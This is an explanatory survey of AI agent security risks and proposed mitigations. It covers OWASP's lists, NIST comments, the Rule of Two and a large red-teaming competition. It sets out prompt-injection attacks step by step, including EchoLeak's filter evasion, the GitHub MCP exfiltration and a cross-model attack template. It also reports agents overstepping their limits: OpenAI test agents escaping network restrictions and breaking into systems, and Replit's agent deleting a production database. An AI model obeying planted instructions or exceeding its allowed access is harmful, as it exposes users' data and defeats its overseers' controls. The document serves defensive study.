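# The riskiest ways to deploy AI agents, and the mitigations proposed for them

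## What an AI agent is made of and how text becomes action

An AI agent is a system in which a language model decides on actions and carries them out through tools, over several steps. When a customer asks about a late parcel, a chatbot describes the refund policy, while an agent with the right tools looks up the order, issues the refund and writes to the customer. People use agents to write software, browse the web, answer mail and handle purchasing. The abilities that make agents useful also create a security problem, since an agent that can send money or delete files can send money to the wrong person or delete the wrong files, sometimes because text written by a stranger led it to do so.

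The word "agent" still has no settled definition, but usage has converged. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. The definition in *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, adds the software that connects the model to its tools and allows for several agents working together. In both definitions, the model is one component of a larger system. The AI developer Anthropic (2026) argues in its reply to NIST that the rest of the system does more than the model to determine what happens when something goes wrong.

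### The parts

The language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the surrounding software has to replay the whole conversation each time, as Willison explains in *How coding agents work*. All the text the model processes in a call, whatever its source, makes up the context window. The window has a maximum size, and the model's own output counts towards it.

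The harness, which NIST calls scaffolding, is the ordinary code around the model. It assembles the context window, passes it to the model, reads the output and carries out any action the output specifies. Willison estimates that a simple harness takes a few dozen lines, though a good one takes much more work.

A tool is a function the agent can call, such as sending an email, querying a database or running a command. The model has access to a tool only through a written description that the harness places in the context window. Some tools come with the harness. Others come from third parties, often through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Third parties also publish "skills", written instructions for particular jobs, and plug-ins that bundle several of these components.

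The harness's protections do not automatically cover these additions. OpenAI's coding agent Codex can run its own command-line tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and processes code can reach. Tools from MCP servers are outside that sandbox and must enforce their own limits, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of the system.

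Memory is whatever the agent stores and later retrieves, such as notes on a user's preferences, summaries of past work, or a file of lessons learned. Since the model retains nothing, stored material affects its output only when the harness copies it back into the context window. Similarly, when the conversation in a single session exceeds a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues from there.

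In many agents, the model plans by writing out the steps it will take. The plan then stays in the context window with the other text and influences what the model writes next. In larger systems, an orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, divides a task among sub-agents, which return their answers as text. Some agents can create sub-agents unprompted, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

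### One request, followed through the loop

Suppose an office manager types, "Check the caterer's latest email and confirm our guest count for Friday." The agent has three tools, which search the manager's mail, read files on the company's shared drive and send mail.

1. The harness builds the context window. It puts in the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the descriptions of the three tools and the manager's request.
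2. The model plans. It writes that it should find the caterer's message first and the guest list second, and ends with a request to search the mail for the caterer's name. Nothing has happened in the world yet. The request is a string of characters in an agreed format.
3. The harness recognises the format and runs the search. This is where a credential comes in: the mail tool presents an access token for the manager's account, and the mail service accepts it.
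4. The search returns the caterer's email, and the harness adds it to the context window. Outside text has now entered, written by somebody who does not work for the company. The caterer wants the final number and also asks whether any guests have allergies.
5. The harness sends the whole text, now longer, back to the model. The model requests the guest list, the drive tool uses a second credential to fetch it, and the list joins the rest. Some of its entries may come from guests who filled in a form.
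6. The model requests an email to the caterer reading "42 guests, two with nut allergies". The harness sends it from the manager's account.
7. The model writes an ordinary reply to the manager instead of another tool request, and the loop ends.

The loop in this example ran three times. Bolin notes that a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control. Each result adds to the text that shapes the next step.

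The manager never mentioned allergies. The agent answered that question because it was in the caterer's email, and the manager would presumably be pleased. But if the email had asked for the guests' home addresses, and the list contained them, the agent would have had the same tools and credentials, and the same kind of prompt to act on. The mail service would not have blocked the request either, because it checks whose token accompanies a request and does not receive the text that led to it.

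### Why the model has no firm line between instructions and data

In a conventional program, the code fixes in advance what input can do. A payroll program can store, sort or print an employee's name, but a name such as "double everyone's salary" would not change anyone's pay. Programmers have often failed to enforce this limit. In SQL injection, text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries fix this flaw by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database engine can never read the input as a command. Processors offer comparable protection by marking regions of memory as writable or executable, but not both.

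An agent's course of action, by contrast, is decided while it runs. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the AI search company Perplexity's reply to NIST, describes prompts as playing the part of code because they steer which tools the agent calls, and some of that text is produced only after the agent starts working. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned web developers against assuming that prompt injection is a familiar problem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, points out that a language model has no separate mechanisms for handling instructions and data, and predicts the next token from a single run of text. For example, a recruiter's system may give the model an instruction to score a CV, followed by the CV itself. If the candidate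 has hidden a line in the CV telling the system to approve it, the model receives that line and the recruiter's instruction as the same kind of text.

Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types malicious instructions to the agent. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in content that the agent reads, such as an email or web page. The candidate with the doctored CV attacks this way, without using the recruiter's system. Indirect injection matters more for agents because much of their work involves reading other people's text.

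Developers assign a role to each piece of text in the context window and train models to give some roles priority over others. In Codex, the order from highest to lowest priority is system, developer, user, assistant. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful but not a hard security boundary.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests why. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role labels and trained simple classifiers to tell, from a model's internal activity, which label a passage carried. Because the wording was the same under every label, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four models, the classifiers still gave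 "user" an average probability of 76% to 88%, and "tool" never more than 20%, so the models were representing text that sounded like a user's as a user's despite its label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% for the planted commands that the classifiers rated least likely to be a user's to 70% for those they rated most likely. The four models were of moderate size, and the largest commercial ones may differ.

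It is still unclear whether the problem is permanent. David C thinks there is a good chance it will never be fixed the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart. Ye and colleagues are more hopeful, and ask what training or model design could produce roles that stay distinct inside the model. The pessimistic view is unproven, but present methods offer no guarantee, so anyone deploying an agent now has to plan for them to fail.

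Even a perfect way to separate instructions from data would not solve the problem. Agents often need to follow instructions they find, such as the documentation for a service they have to use, so a blanket rule against obeying data would make them much less useful. Data can also mislead an agent without containing any instructions. If someone puts a false address in the caterer's contact details, the agent may send the guest list to the wrong person.

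### Four terms from older computer security

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to NIST's request for comments that established security principles still hold for agents but need adapting.

Least privilege means giving a component only the access its present task needs. The principle goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The catering agent needs only one folder on the shared drive, so an owner who grants it access to the whole drive violates the principle.

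A confused deputy is a trusted program that misuses its access at the prompting of someone who has less. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story about a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to update the system's billing file, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. One user named the billing file. According to University of Texas lecture slides on the paper, the system checked whether the compiler could write to that file, found that it could, and let it overwrite the billing records. In a modern version from the Australian Signals Directorate, an employee without administrator rights asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has the access to do so. Hardy's compiler could be fixed, but David C calls language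 models "inherently confusable" and therefore recommends limiting what a confused one can do.

The blast radius is everything that can be damaged or exposed if one component is compromised. For an agent that can read a single folder, the blast radius is that folder, but if the same agent also has the company's stored passwords, it includes every system those passwords open.

Deterministic enforcement means applying a rule with ordinary code outside the model, where no text in the context window can change it. For example, the mail tool can reject any recipient missing from an approved list, however persuasive the caterer's email is. A line in the system prompt forbidding mail to outsiders is less reliable because it is only more text in the context window, and the model may not follow it.

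### Deployment patterns, and harm with and without an attacker

A deployment pattern is a combination of what an agent can do (capabilities), which data and accounts it can reach (access), and how far it goes before a person checks (autonomy). A flaw in one product is narrower. For example, the coding agent Claude Code once ran a common network command without asking the user, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts how instructions hidden in a code file could exploit this to send out secret keys. Requiring approval for that command fixes that flaw but doesn't change the deployment pattern, in which an agent reads strangers' files on a machine that holds secrets and has an outside connection. Security bodies' published lists of agent risks mostly cover patterns or the kinds of failure they produce.

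Those failures happen either because an attacker steers the agent, through planted text, a doctored tool, a false memory or a backdoor in the model, or because the agent errs or oversteps on its own. People who use agents to attack others are a separate subject, which NIST and *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, both leave out.

Failure without an attacker is the less familiar of the two kinds. Anthropic observes that all seven examples in NIST's guide to handling security incidents begin with an attacker, and it offers three hypothetical cases that don't. In the first, a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and those from a certain person, meaning only emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes everything that fits either. In the second, an agent with no access to email passes on a message by writing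 it into a calendar invitation. In the third, an agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budgets and offer letters on a shared drive.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real and much more serious case. During internal tests at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents got around their network restrictions without direction from any outsider and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to the AI platform Hugging Face.

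The distinction affects which defences can help. A filter that looks for malicious instructions doesn't help when there are none. A hard limit on where an agent can send data works whatever the cause, provided that someone has set it and it covers every route. In Anthropic's salary example, the agent had permission to read every document it used, so an access check on each file would not have stopped it.

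## How security practitioners rank the risks

Security specialists have ranked agent failures mainly by pooling their opinions, and in 2026 they began to check those opinions against records of past failures. The best-known results come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that publishes "Top 10" lists of software risks. One of its lists covers agents, and an older one covers applications built on language models in general. NIST has also collected the views of companies, researchers and trade groups, and six national cyber agencies have published their own classification.

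### OWASP's ten risks for agents

OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers contributed during more than a year of research and review. An expert board, with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, also evaluated the list. The last column of the table gives the incident, if any, that the launch article, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, linked to each entry.

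| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident named at launch |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Text the agent reads replaces the user's goal with an attacker's | EchoLeak, in Microsoft's Copilot assistant |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent does harm with a legitimate tool | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits or reuses credentials that give it more access than anyone intended | None |
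| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A third-party tool, prompt, model or agent brings in harmful behaviour | The MCP server for GitHub, a code-hosting service |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False content in memory or the context window steers later work | Google's Gemini |
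| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected agents and grows | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident but false explanation leads a person to approve something harmful | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose | Replit, a coding platform |

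OWASP's explanations of its list give little support for reading the numbering as a ranking. OWASP (2025) describes the ten entries together as the "most critical" risks. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe thousands of comments and extensive expert review, but no vote, score or other method for ordering the entries. The order may reflect some sense of priority, since the press release highlights the first three. Still, the numbers alone are not a good reason for a company to deal with ASI03 before ASI08.

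The evidence behind the entries is also uneven. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these are "not theoretical risks" and describe all ten as things that had already happened, yet they name an incident for only six. Sotiropoulos (2026) gives scenarios for the other four in a slide presentation, *Agentic Security*. In the one for cascading failures, a detection agent mistakes ordinary network traffic for a coordinated attack. Other defence agents accept the alert, and their automatic responses shut down systems that nobody was attacking. This could plainly happen, but the experts are forecasting it rather than reporting an incident. The named incidents also differ in kind. Replit's agent deleted a production database with no attacker involved, while the AutoGPT case was a demonstration by the security firm Positive Security.

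### The 2026 list for language-model applications

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks in order. OWASP published the latest edition in August 2026 and for the first time distinguished between its LLM and agentic lists. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the LLM list covers a model that is a component of an application, and the agentic list covers a model that acts, with tools, memory and downstream consequences. Many products fit both descriptions, and OWASP advises using the lists together.

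| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals private or confidential data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The system can do more than its job requires |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Third-party models, data or software are flawed or tampered with |
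| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Corrupted training data creates biases or backdoors |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled computing runs up costs or disrupts the service |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Credible but false output influences a decision or action |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Outsiders extract the system prompt, tool descriptions or other hidden text |
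| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the stores a system searches for relevant text let attackers plant or expose content |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For this one, the project also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. The project's founder, Steve Wilson, described the process to ReversingLabs, a software security company. Of these records, 6,639, or about 86%, had enough detail for classifiers to sort. The practitioners' vote then counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders said they gave the vote more weight because the list is meant to express a consensus, which one noisy year of data should not overturn. They judged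 a one-quarter weight to be enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the incident records differ widely.

Practitioners' rankings differed most from the incident record on misinformation, which practitioners placed near the bottom but which was near the top of the record. Misinformation rose two places. Advait Patel, a security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs, pointed out that a confidently wrong answer can now go straight into other tools and code instead of only appearing in a chat window. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* concludes that the most expensive failures are the ones with no attacker. The incident counts don't establish that, because they measure how often a problem appears in the record, not what it cost. They also cover language-model applications of every sort, not just agents. But they do suggest that security specialists, whose work centers on adversaries,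 underrate ordinary error.

Prompt injection shows the opposite gap. Practitioners voted it the top risk, but it would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this to a "defence effect", in which teams work so hard to prevent injection that few clean examples reach a public database. This is plausible, but the same data cannot test it. If a low count is read as strong defence and a high count as danger, no count could move prompt injection down the list. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. That is compatible with OWASP's explanation only if defences outside the model stop most attacks, or if successful attacks go unreported. The low count may also come from how incidents are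 recorded. When an injected instruction makes an agent leak a file, whoever writes up the incident may well record it as a data leak.

The weights alone don't explain how prompt injection stayed first. It came first in the vote but at best eleventh by incidents, so a weighted average of the two ranks would have given it at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where a lower score is better. A risk that came second on both counts would have scored 2 and overtaken it. OWASP reports that the vote and the incidents agreed on sensitive information disclosure, but that risk finished second. So the project must have combined something finer than ranks, such as each risk's share of the votes, or applied its judgement again at the end.

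Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, with the vote and the record in agreement. OWASP traces the problem to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) illustrates the three with a tool that summarises email, which needs only to read the user's messages. If it can also send mail, it has excessive functionality. If it can send mail as any employee, it has excessive permissions, and if it can send without the user's confirmation, it has excessive autonomy. An instruction planted in one message could exploit all three at once. OWASP calls the corresponding principle least agency, which extends least privilege by giving an agent only the autonomy its task needs.

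Larry Maccherone, founder of the software firm Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that this high ranking is a mistake. He argued that a system needs considerable agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it makes it less secure. But least agency can give an agent write access to the code it repairs without also giving it access to the company's mail or bank account. Maccherone's stronger objection is that an agent produces its behaviour afresh on every run, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance. He would rather invest in detecting failures quickly and correcting them. In the same article, Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, an identity-software company, said that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is not. A rule that limits an agent to one customer's record works even if nobody can predict what the agent will try. Fast detection is also useful, but it comes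 too late if the agent has already made an irreversible payment.

A risk can fall in the ranking without becoming less serious. Improper output handling fell five places, the furthest of any entry, even though OWASP widened it to include new dangers, such as programs that automatically fetch links in a model's output. Patel says it fell because everything above it became more urgent. Unbounded consumption rose four places, the largest climb, which Mend.io attributes to the practitioners' vote. Eilon Cohen of the security company Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, and that the agent may retry a failed step repeatedly. Limiting the number of requests does little to prevent this, and the operations cost money whether an attacker or a simple loop caused them.

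Neither list rates the severity of a particular flaw in a particular agent. The software industry normally does this with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades flaws from 0 to 10. OWASP is developing an AI counterpart called AIVSS. A third-party profile of the organisation, *OWASP*, dates version 0.8 to March 2026 and describes it as an extension of CVSS 4.0. Such scores could be useful because the same flaw may be trivial in an agent that reads public web pages and disastrous in one that holds a company's passwords.

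### What commenters told NIST

NIST's request for information drew over 80 substantive comments in March 2026. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed them in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, written for the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank. They call indirect prompt injection the "consensus #1 threat" in the comments and say commenters regard defences inside the model as insufficient. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum and the security companies Elastic and CrowdStrike argued for at least one layer of deterministic enforcement.

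The first of these findings is weaker than it sounds, because it is Wallsten and Oh Lam's reading of the filings, not a tally of how many commenters put each threat first. NIST's request may also have influenced the answers. It focused on risks that arise from combining a model's output with other software, and its first example was a model encountering hostile data, "such as in indirect prompt injection". Some commenters also raised other threats. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, named the interactions between multiple agents alongside indirect injection. M3AAWG, an industry group that works against online abuse, asked NIST to pay more attention to memory poisoning, because attacks on a model's training are no longer the only concern.

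The judgement about defences has firmer support because it is based on tests. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, two Washington research organisations, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited adaptive attacks that got past defences more than 90% of the time. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test, as a determined attacker's would be. They don't specify whether the percentage refers to individual attempts or to test cases, so the figure can't be used to predict how often a deployed agent will fail. The high success rate still explains why these commenters would not count a model's refusal as a security control.

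In the abstract to NIST's summary of the responses, Riggs and colleagues report that commenters widely agreed that agents bring novel threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption, but they do not name any threat as the greatest. Commenters asked the government for practical guidance, information-sharing and standards, among other things.

Many companies recommended solutions of the kind they sell. Okta, which sells identity management, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities". GoDaddy, which registers internet domain names, proposed a naming service for agents that builds on domains. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that any one company could capture the process, because the filers come from many parts of the market. They worry more that once NIST chooses a design, courts, insurers and government buyers may treat a voluntary standard as the normal level of care. That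 would give a lasting advantage to the firm whose product already fits the standard.

Some commenters were less concerned with attackers. Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, or between one failure in 1,000 and one in 100,000. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an agent causes harm using access it was supposed to have. This affects risk rankings as well as emergency plans, because a company that defines an incident as a breach by an outsider may never record that an agent deleted the wrong files, and the case is then even less likely to reach a public database.

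### The cyber agencies' five categories

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies sorts risks into five categories, based on where in a system they arise. It doesn't rank the categories, although it calls privilege risks "a key concern" and describes identity as equally important.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access or protecting its credentials badly. In the agencies' example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of that access and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the attacker acts under the agent's identity.

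Design and configuration risks are mistakes that people build into a system before the agent starts work. A system may check permissions only at start-up, for example, which lets an attacker later use an approval that should have lapsed. Behaviour risks concern what the agent then does. An agent told to maximise a server's running time might disable security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies also put manipulation by attackers and deception in this category.

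Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. A small flaw in the orchestrator can make agents replan and hand tasks back and forth until they exhaust the system's resources, and one agent can accept another's invented answer as fact. Finally, accountability risks make it hard to establish what happened. When several agents contribute to a wrong payment, for example, scattered logs and opaque reasoning may hide which one made the error.

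OWASP's agentic list has no separate entry for accountability, perhaps because poor logs do not hurt anyone directly. But they make the other risks harder to learn about. An organisation that cannot reconstruct an agent's actions will have trouble noticing, and therefore reporting, a successful prompt injection.

The agencies' categories overlap. The agencies list the purchasing agent under privilege and the update agent that deletes the firewall logs under behaviour, but both are confused deputies, and the same limit on access would help in both cases. The scheme therefore works better as a checklist for designers than for counting or comparing failures.

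### Where the judgements agree and why they differ

All four groups treat text from outsiders as a serious danger and hold that an agent's access largely determines how much damage it can do. Their agreement is some evidence that they are right, but much of it comes from one community whose members read and review each other's work. Apostol Vassilev, who leads NIST's work on adversarial AI, sat on the review board for OWASP's agentic list. Sotiropoulos names NIST and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre among the bodies that OWASP consulted, and the British centre is also one of the six agencies behind the May guidance. That guidance recommends OWASP's work to anyone analysing threats to an agent, and commenters cited both OWASP lists to NIST.

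Many members of that community also sell security products. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the agent-security company Zenity, was on the same review board, and in OWASP's (2026) announcement of the 2026 LLM list he said companies should start with excessive agency. Security vendors also pay to sponsor the OWASP project. None of this shows that anyone skewed the results, and people who investigate attacks for a living are an obvious group to ask. Commercial interests more likely affect which problems get attention, since a problem has more advocates when companies sell products to address it. That may partly explain why voters rated misinformation so low.

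Commercial interest explains only part of what the experts say. The Frontier Model Forum represents companies that build leading models, and Perplexity's business depends on customers trusting an AI to read the web, yet both told NIST that a model's own defences are not enough. That admission carries more weight than a vendor's praise for its own type of control because it makes their products look less safe. But it also serves their interests by shifting part of the responsibility to whoever deploys the model.

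Votes and incident counts would differ even without commercial interests. Voters can consider dangers that have not yet caused much harm, but they are also influenced by whatever the profession is discussing at the time. Incident counts are based on real events, but they include only those that somebody noticed, classified and made public. To turn a count into a rate, OWASP would need to know how many systems were exposed to each risk and for how long, and to turn that rate into a measure of risk, it would also need to know how bad the results were. Without those figures, a problem that is frequent but minor can rank above one that is rare but severe.

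The categories are also hard to rank because one event often fits several. *Agentic Security* illustrates human-agent trust exploitation with an assistant that tells a finance worker a payment has passed its checks. The worker approves the transfer, which is fraudulent, but the checks relied on a poisoned memory entry, so the case is equally an example of memory poisoning. The presentation's AutoGPT case is listed under unexpected code execution, but it begins with instructions on a web page, which is goal hijack. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index with over 7,000 entries, deals with this overlap by mapping every incident to both OWASP lists. An analyst ranking the categories by number of incidents must either count some events more than once or decide which category matters most for each event.

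The overlap is clearest at the top of the 2026 LLM list. Prompt injection is a way to attack an agent, excessive agency is a condition that lets a successful attacker do something with it, and sensitive information disclosure is one possible result. If a malicious email gets an agent to send a customer file to a stranger, the incident involves all three. Their order is therefore a poor guide to which to tackle first. Prompt injection ranks highest, but present evidence suggests that nobody can reliably prevent it, whereas an agent's owner can already limit which files it opens and where it sends them.

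## Agents that read untrusted content while holding private data

Most known ways of stealing data through an agent require the agent to read text that an outsider could have written, have access to private data, and be able to send information out. Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). If any one of the three is missing, the theft fails. For example, if an agent reads strangers' email and the company's files but can't send anything out, an attacker may still mislead it but won't receive the files.

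The catering agent had all three, since it read an outside firm's email, opened the guest list and sent a reply. A mail tool alone can provide all three, because an inbox holds both strangers' messages and private ones, and the tool can also send mail. Data can also leave in less obvious ways. When an agent opens a web page, it sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, and that address can contain data. Li and colleagues describe a page containing instructions for a browsing agent to read the user's Google Calendar and send the entries to an attacker's server.

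### EchoLeak and the GitHub exploit

Researchers have demonstrated this kind of theft in widely used products. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails, documents and chats. The attack had four stages.

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. They read as though they were meant for the employee and never mention an AI, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection lets the email through.
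2. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question about work, and Copilot searches for relevant material. The attacker has written the email to touch on many topics, so the search is likely to find it. It enters the context window along with confidential material.
3. The model follows the planted instructions. It picks out something sensitive and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot was supposed to remove links to outside sites, but its filter missed links written in one particular format.
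4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request, and it passed the data on to the attacker.

The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers and reported that it had affected no customers. The first protection to fail was a classifier, which estimates whether a text is malicious. The other two were fixed rules in ordinary code. Such rules block only the routes they cover, and each of these left one open.

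Invariant Labs, another security company, described the second attack in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). A programmer has several private code repositories and a public one, where anyone can report a problem. The attacker posts a report there with planted instructions. When the programmer asks an agent to look through the open reports, the agent reads this one and follows its instructions to read the private repositories, which its access token also covers. The agent then puts what it found in a proposed change to the public repository, which anyone can read. In Invariant's demonstration, this exposed the programmer's salary and plans to move abroad.

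OWASP lists this case under supply-chain vulnerabilities, but GitHub's server had no bug. Every request used a valid token and stayed within its permissions. The case is harder to address than EchoLeak, which Microsoft could patch without taking anything away from users, because the data left through a feature that a coding agent needs.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta turned the idea into a design rule in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

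- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties within a single context window should act only with a person's approval or some other reliable check on its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it covers any change the agent can make, such as deleting a file. Under the rule, a web research agent can have A and C if it runs without private data, and an internal coding agent can have B and C if it reads only material from trusted authors.

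The rule's great advantage is that a designer can apply it before anyone has measured how often attacks on a model succeed. But two properties can be enough to do harm. Willison pointed out that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, although an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things doesn't need private data to cause damage. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits a public website could deface the site. Meta could count the website's controls as a sensitive system, which would mean this agent has B as well. But then nearly every system worth attacking would be sensitive, and the rule would forbid most agents with A and C.

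The other pairs leave risks too. An agent with A and B can only answer its user, but a planted review might lead it to recommend an overpriced supplier, and the user might then buy. Li and colleagues count an agent's purchase from the more expensive of two equivalent vendors as a breach of integrity, even though no data has leaked. An agent with B and C reads no untrusted content, but it can still cause harm, as when Replit's agent deleted a production database without an attacker's involvement. Meta offers the rule only as protection against prompt injection and tells designers to keep applying least privilege.

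It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has property A. Some entries in the guest list came from a form that guests filled in, even though the list is on the company's shared drive, which seems trustworthy. An attacker can use documents like this if they count as trustworthy, but if every document containing an outsider's words counts as untrustworthy, few useful office agents will be allowed to run without a person approving their actions.

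### A public test of 13 models

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition to measure how often injected text works. The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it, and it offered $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in every 31 attempts.

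In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary task. Eighteen scenarios involved tools for work such as shopping, finance or health care, 15 involved programming, and in eight the agent operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. The participant wrote one piece of outside content, such as the body of an email, and tried to make the agent take a specified harmful action. Many of these actions did not require sending data out. In one scenario, the participant had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so that the user would miss the deadline. In others, the participant had to get it to insert a backdoor into code or open a garage door.

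Most of the competition's scenarios also required the agent to conceal the attack from the user. Ordinary code checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged whether its final answer hid this. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven checked only the action, and two checked only the answer. Concealment makes a hijacking worse because the user has no reason to look for a problem. The agent's tool-call logs would still show the action, but few people read them.

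Attackers succeeded against every model. They succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of about 19,600. The gap looks larger by scenario, with attackers beating Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 (excluding four from a preliminary round). Attacks on agents working through tools succeeded 4.82% of the time, compared with 3.13% for agents operating a computer and 2.51% for coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the rate was lowest for coding agents because the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, looked more like the models' safety training.

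A model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it resisted attacks. Scores on a test of hard science questions had a correlation of only −0.31 with attackers' success, which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attackers succeeded against them 8.5% and 4.8% of the time, respectively. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked on the analysis, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* therefore recommends that people use comparative security tests when choosing a model.

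The researchers also replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but no attack that had worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. One template, which presented the task as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. So an attacker can develop a method against a strong model and use it on a company that runs a weaker one.

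The percentages don't measure how often real attacks succeed. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew the exact action to aim for, which is usually not true of real attackers. Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off their filters, and most of the models ran without step-by-step reasoning before answering. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn.

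Other features of the count lower the rates. The denominator includes every trial run, even those that participants never submitted for judging. They submitted only about 67,600 attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded. The rates also average over beginners and experts, and a small number of skilled people found a large share of the successful attacks. A company with data worth stealing will probably face attackers more like the experts.

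### Results for newer models

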